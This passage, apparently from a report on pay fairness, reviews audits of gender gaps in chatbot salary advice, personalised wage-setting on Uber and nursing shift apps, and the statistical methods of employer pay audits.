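| Born and colleagues | Applicant | GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B | $1,594 to $15,915 |

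In the last row, Llama had the smallest gap and Claude the largest. The audits used different jobs and prompts, so the table cannot show whether newer models are more biased than older ones, but it gives no sign that the problem had gone away in the newest models tested. Developers have since replaced those models too, and their successors may not have the same gaps.

The men's and women's résumés in Keita and colleagues' main experiment also used different wording, so a man could be "decisive" and a woman "empathetic". A follow-up with 300 résumés and four of the models separated the effect of this wording from that of name, title and pronouns. A man's name, title and pronouns significantly raised the salary in four of eight combinations of model and recruiter, by $911 to $1,731, while wording typical of men raised it in all eight, by $824 to $2,245. Differences between ethnic groups were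 much less consistent. With the ordinary recruiter, GPT-3.5 showed significant differences in 19 of 30 comparisons and Llama in none.

Besides salary advice, Born and colleagues asked the models to rank 25 things a candidate might negotiate. The models tended to rank remote work and parental leave higher for women, and company shares and relocation help higher for men, although the candidates had said nothing about children or what they wanted. A woman who follows such advice may get the terms she asked for but miss out on those that build wealth or lead to promotion.

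### Three possible reasons for a gap

A model may give women lower figures because it has learned from text that women earn less. If it only reproduced that fact, its gap would match the real gap between men and women doing the same job. But models can exaggerate real pay differences. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, the experiment on AI-related job titles, found that real salaries were 2.7% higher for AI jobs than for closely matched ones, while changing the title to an AI-related one raised the models' estimates by about 10%.

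Gerszberg and colleagues point out that their models' overall pay gap between men and women, under 3 cents on the dollar, was smaller than the 16-cent gap among full-time American workers. This comparison offers limited reassurance because the 16 cents includes the effect of men and women doing different jobs, whereas the résumés in the experiment were identical.

The advice could also reflect expected discrimination. Employers sometimes penalise women for bargaining hard, so a cautious adviser might suggest that a woman ask for less. An adviser who expected her to get a low first offer might suggest that she ask for more. If caution were the whole explanation, the gap would appear in advice to applicants but not in advice to employers, since a manager making an offer does not risk that penalty. Geiger and colleagues found this pattern, but their two prompts also differed in how they revealed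 the graduate's sex. Keita and colleagues found gaps on the employer's side, which fear of backlash cannot easily explain.

Some differences have no sensible explanation. On average, the ChatGPT versions in Geiger and colleagues' audit added about $1,400 for a degree from Hogwarts, the school in the Harry Potter books, and about $800 for one from either the University of Michigan or Cambridge State University, which Louisiana had closed as a diploma mill. Keita and colleagues found that telling a model to answer as a senior HR expert raised Llama's average salary figure by 7% and lowered Mistral's by 9%, and that both shifts were larger than the gaps between men and women.

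These causes can operate together, and researchers cannot tell from the audits how much each contributes. Born and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the gaps they found come from the original text, later training or the way the models generate answers. An employer therefore cannot defend a lower figure for a woman by saying that it must reflect something about the market.

### What women earn or what the job pays

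Suppose two-thirds of hospital technicians are men, and men average $33 an hour while women average $30 for the same work. The average for the job is then $32. If a woman asks a chatbot what technicians like her earn, all three figures are accurate answers to some version of her question. Choosing one as a target for her is a value judgment, and a chatbot that replies with a single number has made that judgment without telling her.

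An answer of $30 is defensible if she wants a prediction of what she will be offered. But she is usually asking what to request, and suggesting $30 would make past underpayment her goal. Born and colleagues call it statistical discrimination to apply a group's average to someone who has revealed nothing about her own preferences, even if the average is right. They make the same argument about parental leave and flexible hours. Women may want these more on average, but the researchers cite evidence that the difference shrinks when people can see the long-term cost in pay. A chatbot could ask the user what she wants instead of relying on an average.

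Giving everyone the job's rate solves only part of the problem. OpenAI's *Equipping workers with insights about compensation* (2026) found that nearly all of GPT-5.4's wage estimates were very close to the official medians for those occupations. OpenAI was testing its own product, but the benchmark is public and the result is plausible. This means that the model can report what occupations pay, but the comparison did not test whether it gives men and women the same advice or whether an occupation's pay is fair.

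A language model that accurately reports market pay would give our care assistant a figure of about $19 an hour, whatever her sex. The hospital's own scores and wage line put her job at $26. The model's figure would therefore reflect any undervaluation of care work in the market. But if the model gave her $26 as the figure to ask for, without explanation, she could lose the job if every hospital nearby pays $19.

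The model should give the market rate separately from any correction to it. It can report $19 as the going rate, then add that jobs with similar demands pay more and cite the evidence. The care assistant can decide how much to risk in a negotiation. The hospital decides whether to pay above the market, and a chatbot should not make that decision by raising or lowering the figure without disclosing the change.

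### An offer or a demand

The same figure has different effects depending on who uses it. A technician who opens by asking for $30 starts below the average for her job and will probably end at $30 or lower, whereas if the hospital opens with $30, it saves money and she can still bargain upwards. When both sides have consulted similar chatbots, each may take the other's $30 as confirmation of the market rate, though neither has seen any new evidence.

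Geiger and colleagues found that ChatGPT suggested a higher salary to the graduate than to the manager for the same job, by an average of about $4,300 in the oldest version and $22,900 in GPT-4. Some difference is reasonable because applicants open high and employers open low, but nothing about the job explains why the gap should be five times as large in one version as in another. The average figure for graduates also rose between the June 2023 and May 2024 versions, by about $20,000 according to the paper's text or $34,000 according to its table. At the time, users of the free service could drop back to an older model after about ten questions, and that model suggested lower salaries.

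Employers also start with better information. They have their own pay records and market surveys, while employees may rely on ChatGPT, social media and friends (Fortune, 2025). The hospital knows what it pays its other technicians, so it has little reason to ask a general chatbot for an offer. It can also compare the offers it makes to men and women. A female applicant can see what the chatbot would have told a man with the same résumé only if she asks again and says she is a man.

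### What the fixes achieve

An applicant can leave out her name and pronouns, which makes the advice more equal but not necessarily better. In all four ChatGPT versions, graduates who did not mention their pronouns got lower average figures than those who gave "he/him" or "she/her". Sorokovikova and colleagues add that a chatbot with a memory may already have information about the user's sex from earlier conversations. The hospital would have to remove the descriptive wording from résumés as well as the names, because the wording affected salaries more reliably than the names did. It could do this by giving the model only a standard list of qualifications and experience.

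Telling the model to be fair works poorly. Gerszberg and colleagues added a statement about diversity and fairness to some prompts and asked for reasons in others, but neither reliably reduced the bias. Asking for reasons also made the models up to 40% less likely to hire anyone. Keita and colleagues' prompt described a senior HR expert with fairness training, but the pay gap remained in all five models. They also caution that a model's written rationale is not a record of how it reached its answer, so a rationale that cites skill and responsibility may have had no influence on the salary figure.

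In *What's in a Name?*, Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2024) asked GPT-4 and other models for advice about people with different names, including what salary to offer a security guard, a software developer or a lawyer. Across all their scenarios, the advice was least favorable for names associated with Black women. Adding details in words, such as a job candidate's years of experience, sometimes narrowed the gaps and sometimes widened them. Adding a relevant number that the model could use as a starting point removed the gaps in most scenarios.

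For job offers, however, that number was the candidate's previous salary, which the hospital has good reason to ignore. The job's own pay range would be a fairer starting point and might also steady the answers, though the experiment did not test this. The hospital could go further and supply the factors, levels, weights and wage line. Calculating the salary would then take only arithmetic, which a spreadsheet does more reliably than a chatbot, but the chatbot could help explain the result.

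Asking repeatedly and averaging the answers reduces random variation, but it does not remove bias. If single answers typically vary by s dollars, the typical random error in an average of n answers is

error = s ÷ √n

If the standard deviation of single answers is $4,000, averaging 16 answers cuts the standard error to $1,000. If the model suggests $1,500 less for women, the average for women will still be $1,500 too low. The gaps reported in the audits were differences between averages of many answers.

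Repetition is more useful for finding a pay gap between men and women. The hospital can send its usual prompt many times with a man's details and equally often with a woman's, then compare the average salaries. The typical error in that difference is s × √(2 ÷ n), where s is the standard deviation of the answers and n is the number of answers for each. With 16 answers for each, the error is about $1,400, which could easily hide a $1,500 gap. With 100 for each, it falls to about $570.

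The hospital should run this test on the question its managers actually ask. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent five models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage, and none of their 36 planned comparisons showed a reliable demographic effect. Being listed first helped a candidate as much as any demographic difference measured, and the models nearly always detected an obvious audit. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that models could favour non-White candidates when a job advertisement used inclusive language and mark them down when it stressed cultural fit. A clean result for one prompt may not hold for another, or for the same prompt after the vendor updates the model.

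## Setting one worker's pay from data about that worker

An app that has offered a care assistant two hundred shifts can set her pay using her own replies, rather than treating her as a member of a group, as a chatbot does when it suggests a lower salary for a woman. Critics of personalised pay worry most that firms will use such data to find a worker's reservation wage, the lowest pay she will accept. Uber, the company they most often accuse, denies doing this.

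### Learning what a worker will accept

Suppose the hospital fills spare shifts through an app. The app starts with a guess that care assistants will work for between $15 and $25 an hour. It offers one of them, Ana, a Saturday shift at $20, and she takes it, so her reservation wage that day was at most $20. The next week it offers $17 and she turns it down. The week after, she accepts $18.50. If nothing in Ana's life has changed, her reservation wage is between $17 and $18.50.

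Lives do change, so a practical system would estimate the chance that she accepts each possible wage, using her own record and those of workers like her. It would then choose the wage with the highest

expected gain = (value of the work − wage) × chance that she accepts

A higher offer is more likely to be accepted but leaves less for the hospital. The table compares Ana with Bea, a colleague who has rarely turned down a shift. The chances of acceptance are invented, and an hour of either woman's work is worth $30 to the hospital.

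| Hourly offer | Chance that Ana accepts | Expected gain | Chance that Bea accepts | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $17.00 | 40% | $5.20 | 85% | $11.05 |
| $18.50 | 70% | $8.05 | 95% | $10.93 |
| $20.00 | 90% | $9.00 | 98% | $9.80 |
| $22.00 | 95% | $7.60 | 99% | $7.92 |

The app offers Ana $20 and Bea $17 for the same shift. The calculation doesn't include how well either of them looks after patients. The software updates its estimates after each reply. If Bea takes the $17, it may offer $16 next time, partly to save money and partly to find the lowest pay she will accept.

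Ana can raise her future offers by refusing low ones, if she can afford to lose the shifts. Bea may accept every offer because she lives next door and likes the work, or because her rent is due, and the software can set her pay without information about which reason applies.

Much pay varies without being personal in this sense. A hospital may pay everyone $4 an hour extra at night, and an app may raise every offer during a snowstorm. The test is whether another worker with the same qualifications would have seen the same offer for the same shift at the same moment. Merit pay does depend on data about the worker, but those data are supposed to describe how well she works.

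Critics use a broader term than personalised pay, "algorithmic wage discrimination", which the law professor Veena Dubal popularised. *On Algorithmic Wage Discrimination* (Dubal, 2023) defines it as paying individuals different hourly wages for broadly similar work, using changing formulas and detailed data on things such as location, demand and behaviour. The definition also covers decisions about who gets which job. A fare increase for every driver in a district could therefore count as algorithmic wage discrimination without being personalised pay, so evidence of algorithmic wage discrimination is not automatically evidence of personalised pay.

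### Who gains and who loses

Suppose a firm has three identical tasks, each worth $30 to it, and three workers who will accept no less than $15, $22 and $28 respectively. If it must pay everyone the same, it pays $22, which attracts two workers and leaves it $16. A wage of $15 would attract one worker and leave it $15, and a wage of $28 would attract all three but leave it only $6.

If the employer can pay each worker the lowest wage she would accept, it hires all three and keeps $15 + $8 + $2 = $25. The last column of the table shows the same case with a $22 pay floor added.

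| | One wage | Personal wages | Personal wages, minimum $22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker who will accept $15 | $22 | $15 | $22 |
| Worker who will accept $22 | $22 | $22 | $22 |
| Worker who will accept $28 | No work | $28 | $28 |
| Firm keeps | $16 | $25 | $18 |
| Workers get above their minimums | $7 | $0 | $7 |
| Total gain | $23 | $25 | $25 |

The efficiency case rests on the third task. A worker was willing to do it for less than it was worth, but the firm didn't hire her when it had to pay everyone the same wage. With personal wages it does, which adds $2 to the total gain. The firm's profit rises by $9, though, and the other $7 comes out of the first worker's pay. The third worker now has a job, but her $28 wage is only just enough for her to accept it.

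Average pay among those who work falls only from $22 to $21.67, so a firm could truthfully report that personal wages had left average pay about the same.

The fairness objection is that the first worker gets $13 less than the third for the same task because she would settle for less. She does the task no worse, and other employers may pay the usual rate for it. If she will take $15 because she is in debt or has no other offers, she is paid less the more she needs the work.

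Need can also raise a worker's reservation wage. The third worker may hold out for $28 because she has to pay a babysitter, so a single wage of $22 for everyone would exclude her. Ordinary salary negotiation already rewards people who can wait for a better offer, but the app has a record of every offer the worker has taken, and she has no record of what it pays anyone else.

Competition limits the practice. If a second firm offers the first worker $22, she will no longer accept $15 from this one. Personal wages therefore save a firm the most money when its workers have few alternatives or can't easily compare them.

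The minimum of $22 addresses much of the fairness objection, and the third task still gets done. The firm still does better than it did with one wage, and the first worker keeps her $7. In this example, efficiency justifies paying more to someone who needs more, but not paying less to someone who would take less. However, a minimum can leave other tasks undone. If a fourth task were worth only $18 to the firm, the firm wouldn't pay $22 for it, although the first worker might have done it for $15.

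### What drivers and nurses describe

Starting in 2014, Dubal spent more than eight years among Uber and Lyft drivers who were organising for better conditions, mostly in the San Francisco Bay Area. She spent thousands of hours at meetings, protests and hearings, on group calls and in individual conversations. She discloses that she also spoke publicly in support of the drivers.

Until 2022 Uber paid drivers in California a base fare for time and distance. It then introduced upfront fares, in which the app shows the pay for a whole trip but not how it was calculated. The Markup (2022) reported Uber's argument that this was more transparent, because drivers would see the fare and the destination before accepting, as many had asked. Upfront fares also give Uber more information about each driver's reservation wage, whether or not Uber uses it. A driver who accepts a trip without knowing the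 fare reveals little about that wage, but one who turns down $9 and then takes $11 reveals much more.

Drivers told Dubal that two additions to the base fare, the surge and the quest, differed between individuals. The surge raises pay at busy times. A driver named Ben said that when the typical surge is 10, someone else might see 8. The quest is a bonus of perhaps $50 to $200 for completing a hundred rides in a week. Uber offered quests only to some drivers, and the amounts could differ. Many drivers also believed that the app sent them fewer rides as they neared the target, a complaint that came up 28 times in Dubal's interviews and notes between 2020 and 2022.

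This is good evidence of what drivers see on their screens and how they feel about it. Many described the work as gambling and blamed themselves when friends earned more. Their accounts are much weaker evidence of how the software works. A driver who needs two more rides for a bonus will notice a wait that he would otherwise forget. Drivers who join a campaign may also have had worse experiences than those who don't.

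Memory is a poor guide to pay. A drivers' group in California worked with researchers to analyse the records of 55 drivers and estimated that they earned an average of $6.20 an hour after expenses and lost benefits. Many drivers did not believe the figure until they went through the numbers.

For *Uber for Nursing*, Wells and Spilda (2024) interviewed and surveyed 15 registered nurses and 14 nursing assistants who had used at least one of four American nursing apps: CareRev, Clipboard Health, ShiftKey and ShiftMed. Two nurses could get different pay from the same app for working at the same hospital at the same time. Wells and Spilda write that apps "may" base pay on what a nurse accepted before, how often she bids, or her debts. The interviews could not establish whether any of the apps do so.

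On ShiftKey, a worker bids for a shift by naming an hourly rate, and the lowest bids win. Her bid gives the app the most useful fact for setting her pay, which is a rate she would work for. AI Now Institute's *Primer on Gig Nursing* (2026), which draws on the same interviews, describes Aisha, a nursing assistant in Georgia. The app sometimes recommends that she bid $23.25 and sometimes $25.58. If she bids too high, it labels her bid "Fair", and if she bids too many times, it tells her to take the facility's default rate. She does not know why some of her colleagues get more.

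If an auction pays the winner her own bid, a worker who bids her true minimum earns nothing above it. If it instead pays the winner the second-lowest bid, the worker in the earlier example who would accept $15 gets $22, and she has no reason to hide her minimum. Both auctions pick the same person for the shift, but they divide the gain between worker and employer differently.

App work can still pay better than a regular job. The nursing assistants in the study reported earning an average of $22 an hour, against $18.33 for employed nursing assistants nationally. Fees reduce this advantage. Aisha would pay up to $11.69 for quick access to her pay from an eight-hour shift at $23.25 an hour, which would leave her about $21.80 an hour. Unpaid time spent bidding, cancelled shifts and missing benefits reduce the advantage further. Of the 29 workers, 14 said they could not live on app income alone.

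### What drivers' own records show

British and European data protection law lets people ask a company for the data it holds about them. In *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) used such requests to study 258 Uber drivers in the UK, working with the non-profit Worker Info Exchange. The records cover more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024.

Uber used to keep a fixed share of each fare in the UK, first 20% and later 25%. In February 2023 it began to introduce dynamic pricing, which sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip. The researchers compared the years before and after, adjusting for inflation but not for drivers' costs such as fuel.

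| Average pay per hour | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting all time available for work | £22.20 | £19.06 | −14% |
| Counting only time on a trip or driving to one | £37.01 | £35.91 | −3% |

The two rows differ only in whether they count waiting. Together they imply that the paid share of drivers' working time fell from about 60% to 53%, so most of the drop in the first row came from longer waits between jobs. Extra waiting costs Uber very little. Whoever defines an hour's work can make the same change look large or small.

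Drivers' average share of the fare stayed at 75%, as Uber had said, but the median fell to 71%, and on some trips Uber kept more than half. Uber tended to take a bigger share of the more expensive trips, so the average understates its share of total fares. For example, if a driver keeps 90% of a £10 fare and 60% of a £40 fare, the driver's average share is 75%, but Uber has kept £17 of the £50, or 34%. Binns and colleagues estimate that the amount Uber kept per hour of driving, before its other costs, rose from £8.47 between 2020 and early 2022 to £11.70 in 2023–24.

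Of the 114 drivers with complete records for both years, 93 earned less per hour after the change and 21 earned more, though the two groups had earned similar amounts before. The drivers who earned more had slightly higher acceptance rates, the opposite of what one would expect if Uber were cutting the pay of drivers who accept every trip. This does not rule out personalised pay, because drivers who accept more trips also spend less time waiting, which could outweigh lower fares.

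The researchers also trained a statistical model to predict the pay for a trip from more than 60 variables, such as distance, duration and time of day. A model trained on trips from 2022 predicted 2023 pay much less accurately than guessing the average. But models trained and tested on trips from the same year accounted for 86% of the variation in pay in 2023 and 89% in 2024. The pay rules had changed, and drivers could no longer rely on what they had learned, but pay still depended mostly on the trip.

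That leaves between a tenth and a seventh of the variation for everything the variables missed, including sudden changes in demand and any personal adjustment. Even this small share could include pay differences that matter, because long trips pay so much more than short ones that distance and time will dominate any such model. A firm could pay one driver 5% less than another on every trip, and the model would fit almost as well.

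The researchers acknowledge that the study has limits. Uber has about 100,000 drivers in the UK, and those who volunteered their records may already have been unhappy. More drivers joined during the period and demand changed, so the researchers cannot tell how much of the fall in pay came from dynamic pricing.

*FairFare* (2025), a project that collects trip data from drivers through an online tool, analysed 76,625 rides by 45 American drivers between 2017 and 2024. Passengers paid an average of $24.71, of which drivers received $13.60 (55%), plus tips. The remainder includes fees as well as the platform's cut. A low share for drivers may be unfair, but that is a separate complaint from personalised pay, because a company could take 45% of every fare and still pay all its drivers by the same rule.

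### Uber's denials and how to test them

Uber has repeatedly denied personalising pay. In a 2021 letter that Dubal quotes, it called suggestions of pricing based on user profiles "completely unfounded and factually incorrect". Dubal comments that outsiders cannot judge the letter's accuracy. In April 2025 a spokesperson said that "Uber does not personalize fares for drivers or riders", a statement that Fortune (2026) repeated in an article about passengers' complaints.

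Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, complicated the denials in February 2024, when he told investors that Uber could target different trips to different drivers based on their preferences or on "behavioral patterns that they're showing us". He described the aim as "the right trip at the right price to the right driver". Computer Weekly's *Uber CEO denies pricing algorithm uses ‘behavioural patterns’* reports that Uber said he was talking about drivers' preferences, such as the trips they like, and that it was still "categorically false" to say the company sets individual prices from personal data.

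Both statements could be true. Suppose each trip pays the same whoever drives it, and two half-hour trips pay $9 and $13. One driver accepts anything, and another refuses trips below $12. If the app detects this and sends the $9 trips to the first driver and the $13 trips to the second, the first earns $18 per hour of driving and the second earns $26. No fare was set for a particular driver, but the drivers' earnings depend on what each will accept. A denial about fares does not cover this, which is why Dubal includes the allocation of work in her definition. Khosrowshahi's phrase about the right price is harder to reconcile with the denial, but it was a spoken remark to investors, not a description of the software.

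Drivers have run their own tests. WFDD (2023), an American public radio station, carried a report on two brothers who sat in the same room with their Uber apps open. They saw nearly identical jobs, but the app offered one of them slightly more. San Francisco Public Press reports that other drivers found pay differences for the same route, and that results on Lyft were similar. Uber disputed the drivers' conclusions and called the account one-sided.

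Such tests can show that two people got different offers, but not why. Demand may have changed in the seconds between the offers, or one brother may have qualified for a bonus. Companies also run experiments that assign prices at random, and according to *FairFare*, Uber acknowledges on its website that it may test pricing in ways it has not described. Random prices are unfair to whoever gets the low one, but they are not based on an estimate of the driver's reservation wage.

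In a better test, researchers would randomly assign half of a group of drivers to accept every offer for a month and the other half to refuse anything below a set rate. Members of both groups would then wait in the same places and record what the app offered them for the same trips. If the first group consistently got lower offers, their past acceptances would be the most likely reason. If both groups got equal offers for each trip but the first group got more of the badly paid trips, that would suggest a difference in how the app allocates trips. The experiment would be expensive because someone would have to compensate drivers for income they lost by following its rules.

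The company could settle the question far more easily by giving an independent auditor access to its pricing system. The auditor could take past trips, swap in another driver's record and see whether the fare changed. The auditor would have to run the same test on the system that decides who sees each trip. Drivers cannot run this test with their own records, which do not show what the app would have offered somebody else.

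### What a formula that ignores sex can still decide

Groups can earn different amounts even when the same formula sets everyone's pay. In *The Gender Earnings Gap in the Gig Economy*, Cook, Diamond and colleagues (2021) studied more than a million Uber drivers in the United States and found that women earned about 7% less than men, although neither the pay formula nor the system that assigned riders took account of a driver's sex. One of the researchers, Jonathan Hall, was an Uber economist.

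The study attributes the whole gap to experience on the platform, where drivers work, and how fast they drive. Differences in the hours of the week that men and women worked explained little of it. The study describes where people drive as reflecting their "preferences and constraints". Dubal objects that this makes drivers seem responsible for the gap, when Uber's way of setting pay turned those differences into unequal pay.

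Cook and colleagues and Dubal answer separate questions. Cook and colleagues identify how the men and women differed, and nothing in their findings suggests that Uber priced women's work separately. Dubal is right that the differences had no fixed price until someone wrote a formula. Speed is a clear example. A ten-mile trip lasts 20 minutes at 30 miles an hour and 24 minutes at 25. The table applies three invented pay rules to this trip, leaving out the time between trips.

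| Pay rule | Faster driver, per hour | Slower driver, per hour | Slower driver earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 a mile plus 20 cents a minute | $42 | $37 | 12% less |
| Fixed fare of $14 | $42 | $35 | 17% less |
| 70 cents a minute | $42 | $42 | The same |

A firm that pays drivers mostly by the mile has decided that arriving sooner deserves a higher hourly wage. This is defensible because passengers are usually in a hurry and faster drivers can carry more of them. But speed can also endanger passengers and pedestrians, and the formula does not reward careful driving. Paying only by the minute rewards dawdling. A firm could instead pay by the minute up to a reasonable time for the route, which would remove the reward for hurrying and limit the reward for going slowly. A fixed fare, such as an upfront fare that does not change with the time taken, rewards speed most.

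A hospital would face the same choice if it considered paying care assistants for each patient they wash. If it did pay this way, an assistant who hurried would earn more per hour than one who stopped to talk to a frightened patient, and the hospital would have decided what good care is without discussing it.

Where people drive raises a similar issue. If a woman avoids certain districts late at night because she feels unsafe there, a formula that pays well for trips from those districts treats her caution as a preference, and she earns less. Experience looks more like merit, since a driver who knows the city serves passengers better. But drivers also learn how to work the app, such as where to wait and which offers to refuse. That knowledge is valuable only because the pay rules are hard to see, and the British records suggest that a change in the rules can make much of it useless.

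Dubal also cites the study's finding that earnings per hour fell slightly as drivers worked more hours in a week, which fits drivers' suspicion that the app pays less to people who depend on it. A single pay formula for all drivers could produce the same pattern, because someone who drives fifty hours a week has to work some quiet hours that someone who drives ten can avoid.

Personalised pay could create further pay gaps between groups. If women accept lower offers from an app, as they tend to ask for lower salaries, software that learns from acceptances would pay them less even if it did not record their sex.

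### How far the practice has spread

In *How artificial intelligence uncouples hard work from fair wages*, published by the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, Wilneida Negrón and Dubal looked for signs of this practice beyond the apps. They reviewed 500 vendors of AI products for managing workers and judged 20 of them, or 4%, to be at high risk of producing what they call surveillance pay. Five of the 20 sold products for customer service, four for healthcare, one for deliveries and one for manufacturing, while nine served several industries. Sixteen linked their products to payroll or personnel systems, and most products did not show workers the data or reasoning behind their pay.

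The review shows that employers can buy software that monitors workers and sends the results to payroll. It studied vendors, so it does not show how many employers use the software to change anyone's wage. Much of its assessment relies on inference from product features, with phrases such as "very likely" and "we suspect". Some inference was unavoidable because vendors rarely advertise that they can hold down wages, but a link to payroll may only transfer hours worked.

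Most of the uses the review describes are also closer to merit pay than to the example of Ana and Bea. Software that scores a call-centre worker's conversations and adjusts her bonus may be intrusive and often wrong, but its stated purpose is to measure her work. Finding the lowest pay she would accept is a different purpose, and the review offers little direct evidence that ordinary employers pursue it. Negrón and Dubal want legislators to ban automated pay based on real-time data for either purpose.

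Nursing apps have brought the bidding model to hospitals and care homes. Wells and Spilda report that one of these apps, ShiftMed, advertises that its software can "intelligently route labor needs to the lowest-cost workforce". That might mean choosing the nurse who will accept the lowest pay, but it could equally mean using a hospital's own staff before calling an expensive agency.

There is no good count of how many employers do this with ordinary payrolls, because the OECD's survey did not ask about setting wages. Employers have more to gain from the practice when they fill work one shift at a time than when they hire people for years at a published rate, because each offer is another chance to learn what someone will accept.

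A hospital that buys shift-filling software can learn more about its own system than any of these studies could. It can ask the vendor to list every input about the individual worker and to say whether past acceptances, requests for early payment or the number of shifts applied for affect the wage or the order in which workers see a shift. It can then enter the same shift for two equally qualified care assistants, one who accepts every shift and one who often refuses, and compare the offers.

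## Checking a pay model for unfair differences

Comparing an app's offers to two care assistants can expose one unfair wage, but checking a whole payroll requires a pay audit. An analyst groups people who do comparable work, chooses which facts about them may explain differences in pay, and estimates how much of the difference between men and women, or between other groups, remains unexplained. Economists call this remainder the adjusted pay gap. If it is too big, the employer raises some people's pay and repeats the analysis to see whether the raises worked.

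OFCCP, the US Labor Department office that checked federal contractors for pay discrimination, sets out these steps in detail in *Analysis of Contractor Compensation Practices During a Compliance Evaluation* (2018). In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order behind those checks, and Ogletree Deakins, an employment law firm, reports that OFCCP has since rescinded the regulations. Any employer can still use the method, though, because it relies on ordinary statistics.

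### Whose pay to compare

OFCCP grouped people it would expect an employer to pay the same, based on their tasks, skill, effort, responsibility, working conditions and qualifications. It followed the employer's job structure if the structure seemed reasonable. The EU's 2026 toolkit uses job evaluation instead. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, larger employers that follow the toolkit treat each 10% band of the total evaluation score as one category.

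The choice of which jobs to compare can decide the result before anyone runs a statistical test. If the hospital compares care assistants only with each other, at $19 an hour, and technicians only with each other, at $32, it finds no gap. Under the EU method, the two jobs score 696 and 684 points out of 1,000, which puts them in the same band, so the $13 difference counts as a gap. But five more points, far less than a typical rating error, would move the care assistant's job into the next band, and the two jobs would no longer be compared.

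Comparing groups that are too broad can also hide differences. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, found that women were 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, which is not a significant difference. But salary gaps between men and women appeared within 15 of 20 sectors and were significant in 12. The largest gap was €2,012, in internet and technology.

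As groups are defined more narrowly, they soon become too small to test. Google analyses a group only if it has at least 30 people, including at least five from each demographic group in the comparison. Bloomberg's *Google's Equal-Pay Claim for Women Comes With an Asterisk* reported in 2018 that such rules had left out 11% of the company's staff, including everyone at senior vice president level or above.

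### Estimating the adjusted gap

Most analysts use multiple regression, as employers do to derive weights, and include each worker's sex:

log(pay) = a + Σ bᵢxᵢ + cF

The x's are the control variables, such as grade, experience and location. F is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, whereas in the percent-female correction F was the share of women in a job. The logarithm turns dollar differences into percentages. With natural logarithms the adjusted gap is 1 − eᶜ, so a c of −0.05 means women earn 4.9% less than men with the same values of the controls.

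Readers can misstate a pay gap if they assume the wrong type of logarithm. *Evaluating Gender Wage Inequality in Academia using Causal Inference Methods* (2025) reports average pay of $134,169 for male academics and $118,460 for women, a raw gap of 11.7%. One regression gave a coefficient of −0.0321 and an adjusted gap of 7.1%. Those two figures agree only in base-10 logarithms. A reader who assumed natural logarithms would calculate a gap of 3.2% from the same coefficient.

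Now take an employer with two grades, where everyone in a grade earns the same.

| | Pay | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher grade | $80,000 | 60 | 30 |
| Lower grade | $50,000 | 40 | 70 |
| Average pay | | $68,000 | $59,000 |

Women earn $9,000 less on average, a gap of 13.2%. If the analyst adds grade as a control, the adjusted gap is zero.

Economists often split the raw gap into an explained and an unexplained part. They work out what women would earn on average if the employer paid them like men with the same characteristics:

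explained part = men's average − women's average at men's pay rates

unexplained part = women's average at men's pay rates − women's actual average

Here women would average $59,000 at men's rates, so grade explains the whole $9,000 gap. Suppose instead that women in the higher grade earn only $76,000. Women's average falls to $57,800, and the gap grows to $10,200, of which $9,000 is explained and $1,200 unexplained. But the analyst could equally use women's pay rates as the standard for both groups. The same payroll would then give an explained part of $7,800 and an unexplained part of $2,400, twice as large as before.

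Other technical choices matter about as much. *The Gender Pay Gap Revisited with Big Data* (Strittmatter and Wunsch, 2021) presents 180 estimates of the unexplained gap for 1.7 million Swiss employees, all using the same employee characteristics. Better methods reduced the estimated gap by up to 50%. One reason is that 89% of women in the private sector had no male counterpart who matched them on every characteristic. For those women, a standard regression extrapolates from men with different characteristics. Strittmatter and Wunsch recommend matching men and women exactly on the most important characteristics and approximately on the rest. This makes the comparison fairer but excludes women with no close male counterpart, who may include those in jobs that few men do.

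### Controls that may carry discrimination

A pay difference is "explained" in this sense if it correlates with a control variable, whether or not that control is fair. Suppose 30 of the women in the lower grade are as qualified as the men in the higher one, and the employer placed them too low because they were women. Each woman loses $30,000 a year, and together they lose $900,000, but an audit that controls for grade finds no gap.

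Auditors call a control variable "tainted" if discrimination has influenced it. OFCCP told its staff to control for grade and performance ratings where they could, but also to test every variable for neutrality and leave out any that were tainted. *Distributional Random Forests* (2020), a statistics paper, uses "resolving" for the opposite case, a variable through which pay differences can arise without counting as discrimination. A regression can show how much of the pay gap arises through grade, but somebody has to decide whether grade is resolving or tainted.

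| Control | Case for including it | Case for leaving it out | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade | Senior jobs demand more, so a manager and a trainee are not comparable | The employer may hire or promote some groups into grades that are too low | Compare the grades of people with the same qualifications |
| Performance rating | Without it, a fair reward for better work can look like bias | The manager who gave a biased rating may also have set the raise | Compare ratings with output or later performance |
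| Prior pay | It may reflect skills missing from the records, or an offer the employer had to match | It can import an earlier employer's underpayment | See whether it predicts performance in the new job |

Evidence from one employer does not show whether another should control for employee ratings. At the service company Castilla studied, controlling for performance ratings exposed the unequal raises. At the retail chain with the nine-box grid, controlling for potential ratings would have hidden part of the problem, because those ratings were biased against women.

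Leaving out every doubtful control would make an employer that grades people fairly look guilty, but deciding which ones to keep can be hard. For example, the Swiss government's audit software, Logib, controls for years at the company and for potential experience, but not for the years someone has actually worked. In a study for the Swiss Federal Office for Gender Equality, researchers decided against adding actual experience and several other factors because these could be discriminatory or would be too much work for companies to collect. Strittmatter and Wunsch, whose data also lacked actual experience, thought that omitting it made violations of equal pay look larger than they were, since women have less actual experience on average.

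An employer can estimate the gap with and without each disputed control and publish both figures. *Does the Gender Wage Gap Originate at Labor Market Entry?* (2026) makes this comparison for South Korean graduates. Women earned about 5% less than men with similar degrees and grades, and about 3% less after further controls for firm size, industry, region and public-sector work. The second figure leaves out most of the effect of men and women entering different jobs.

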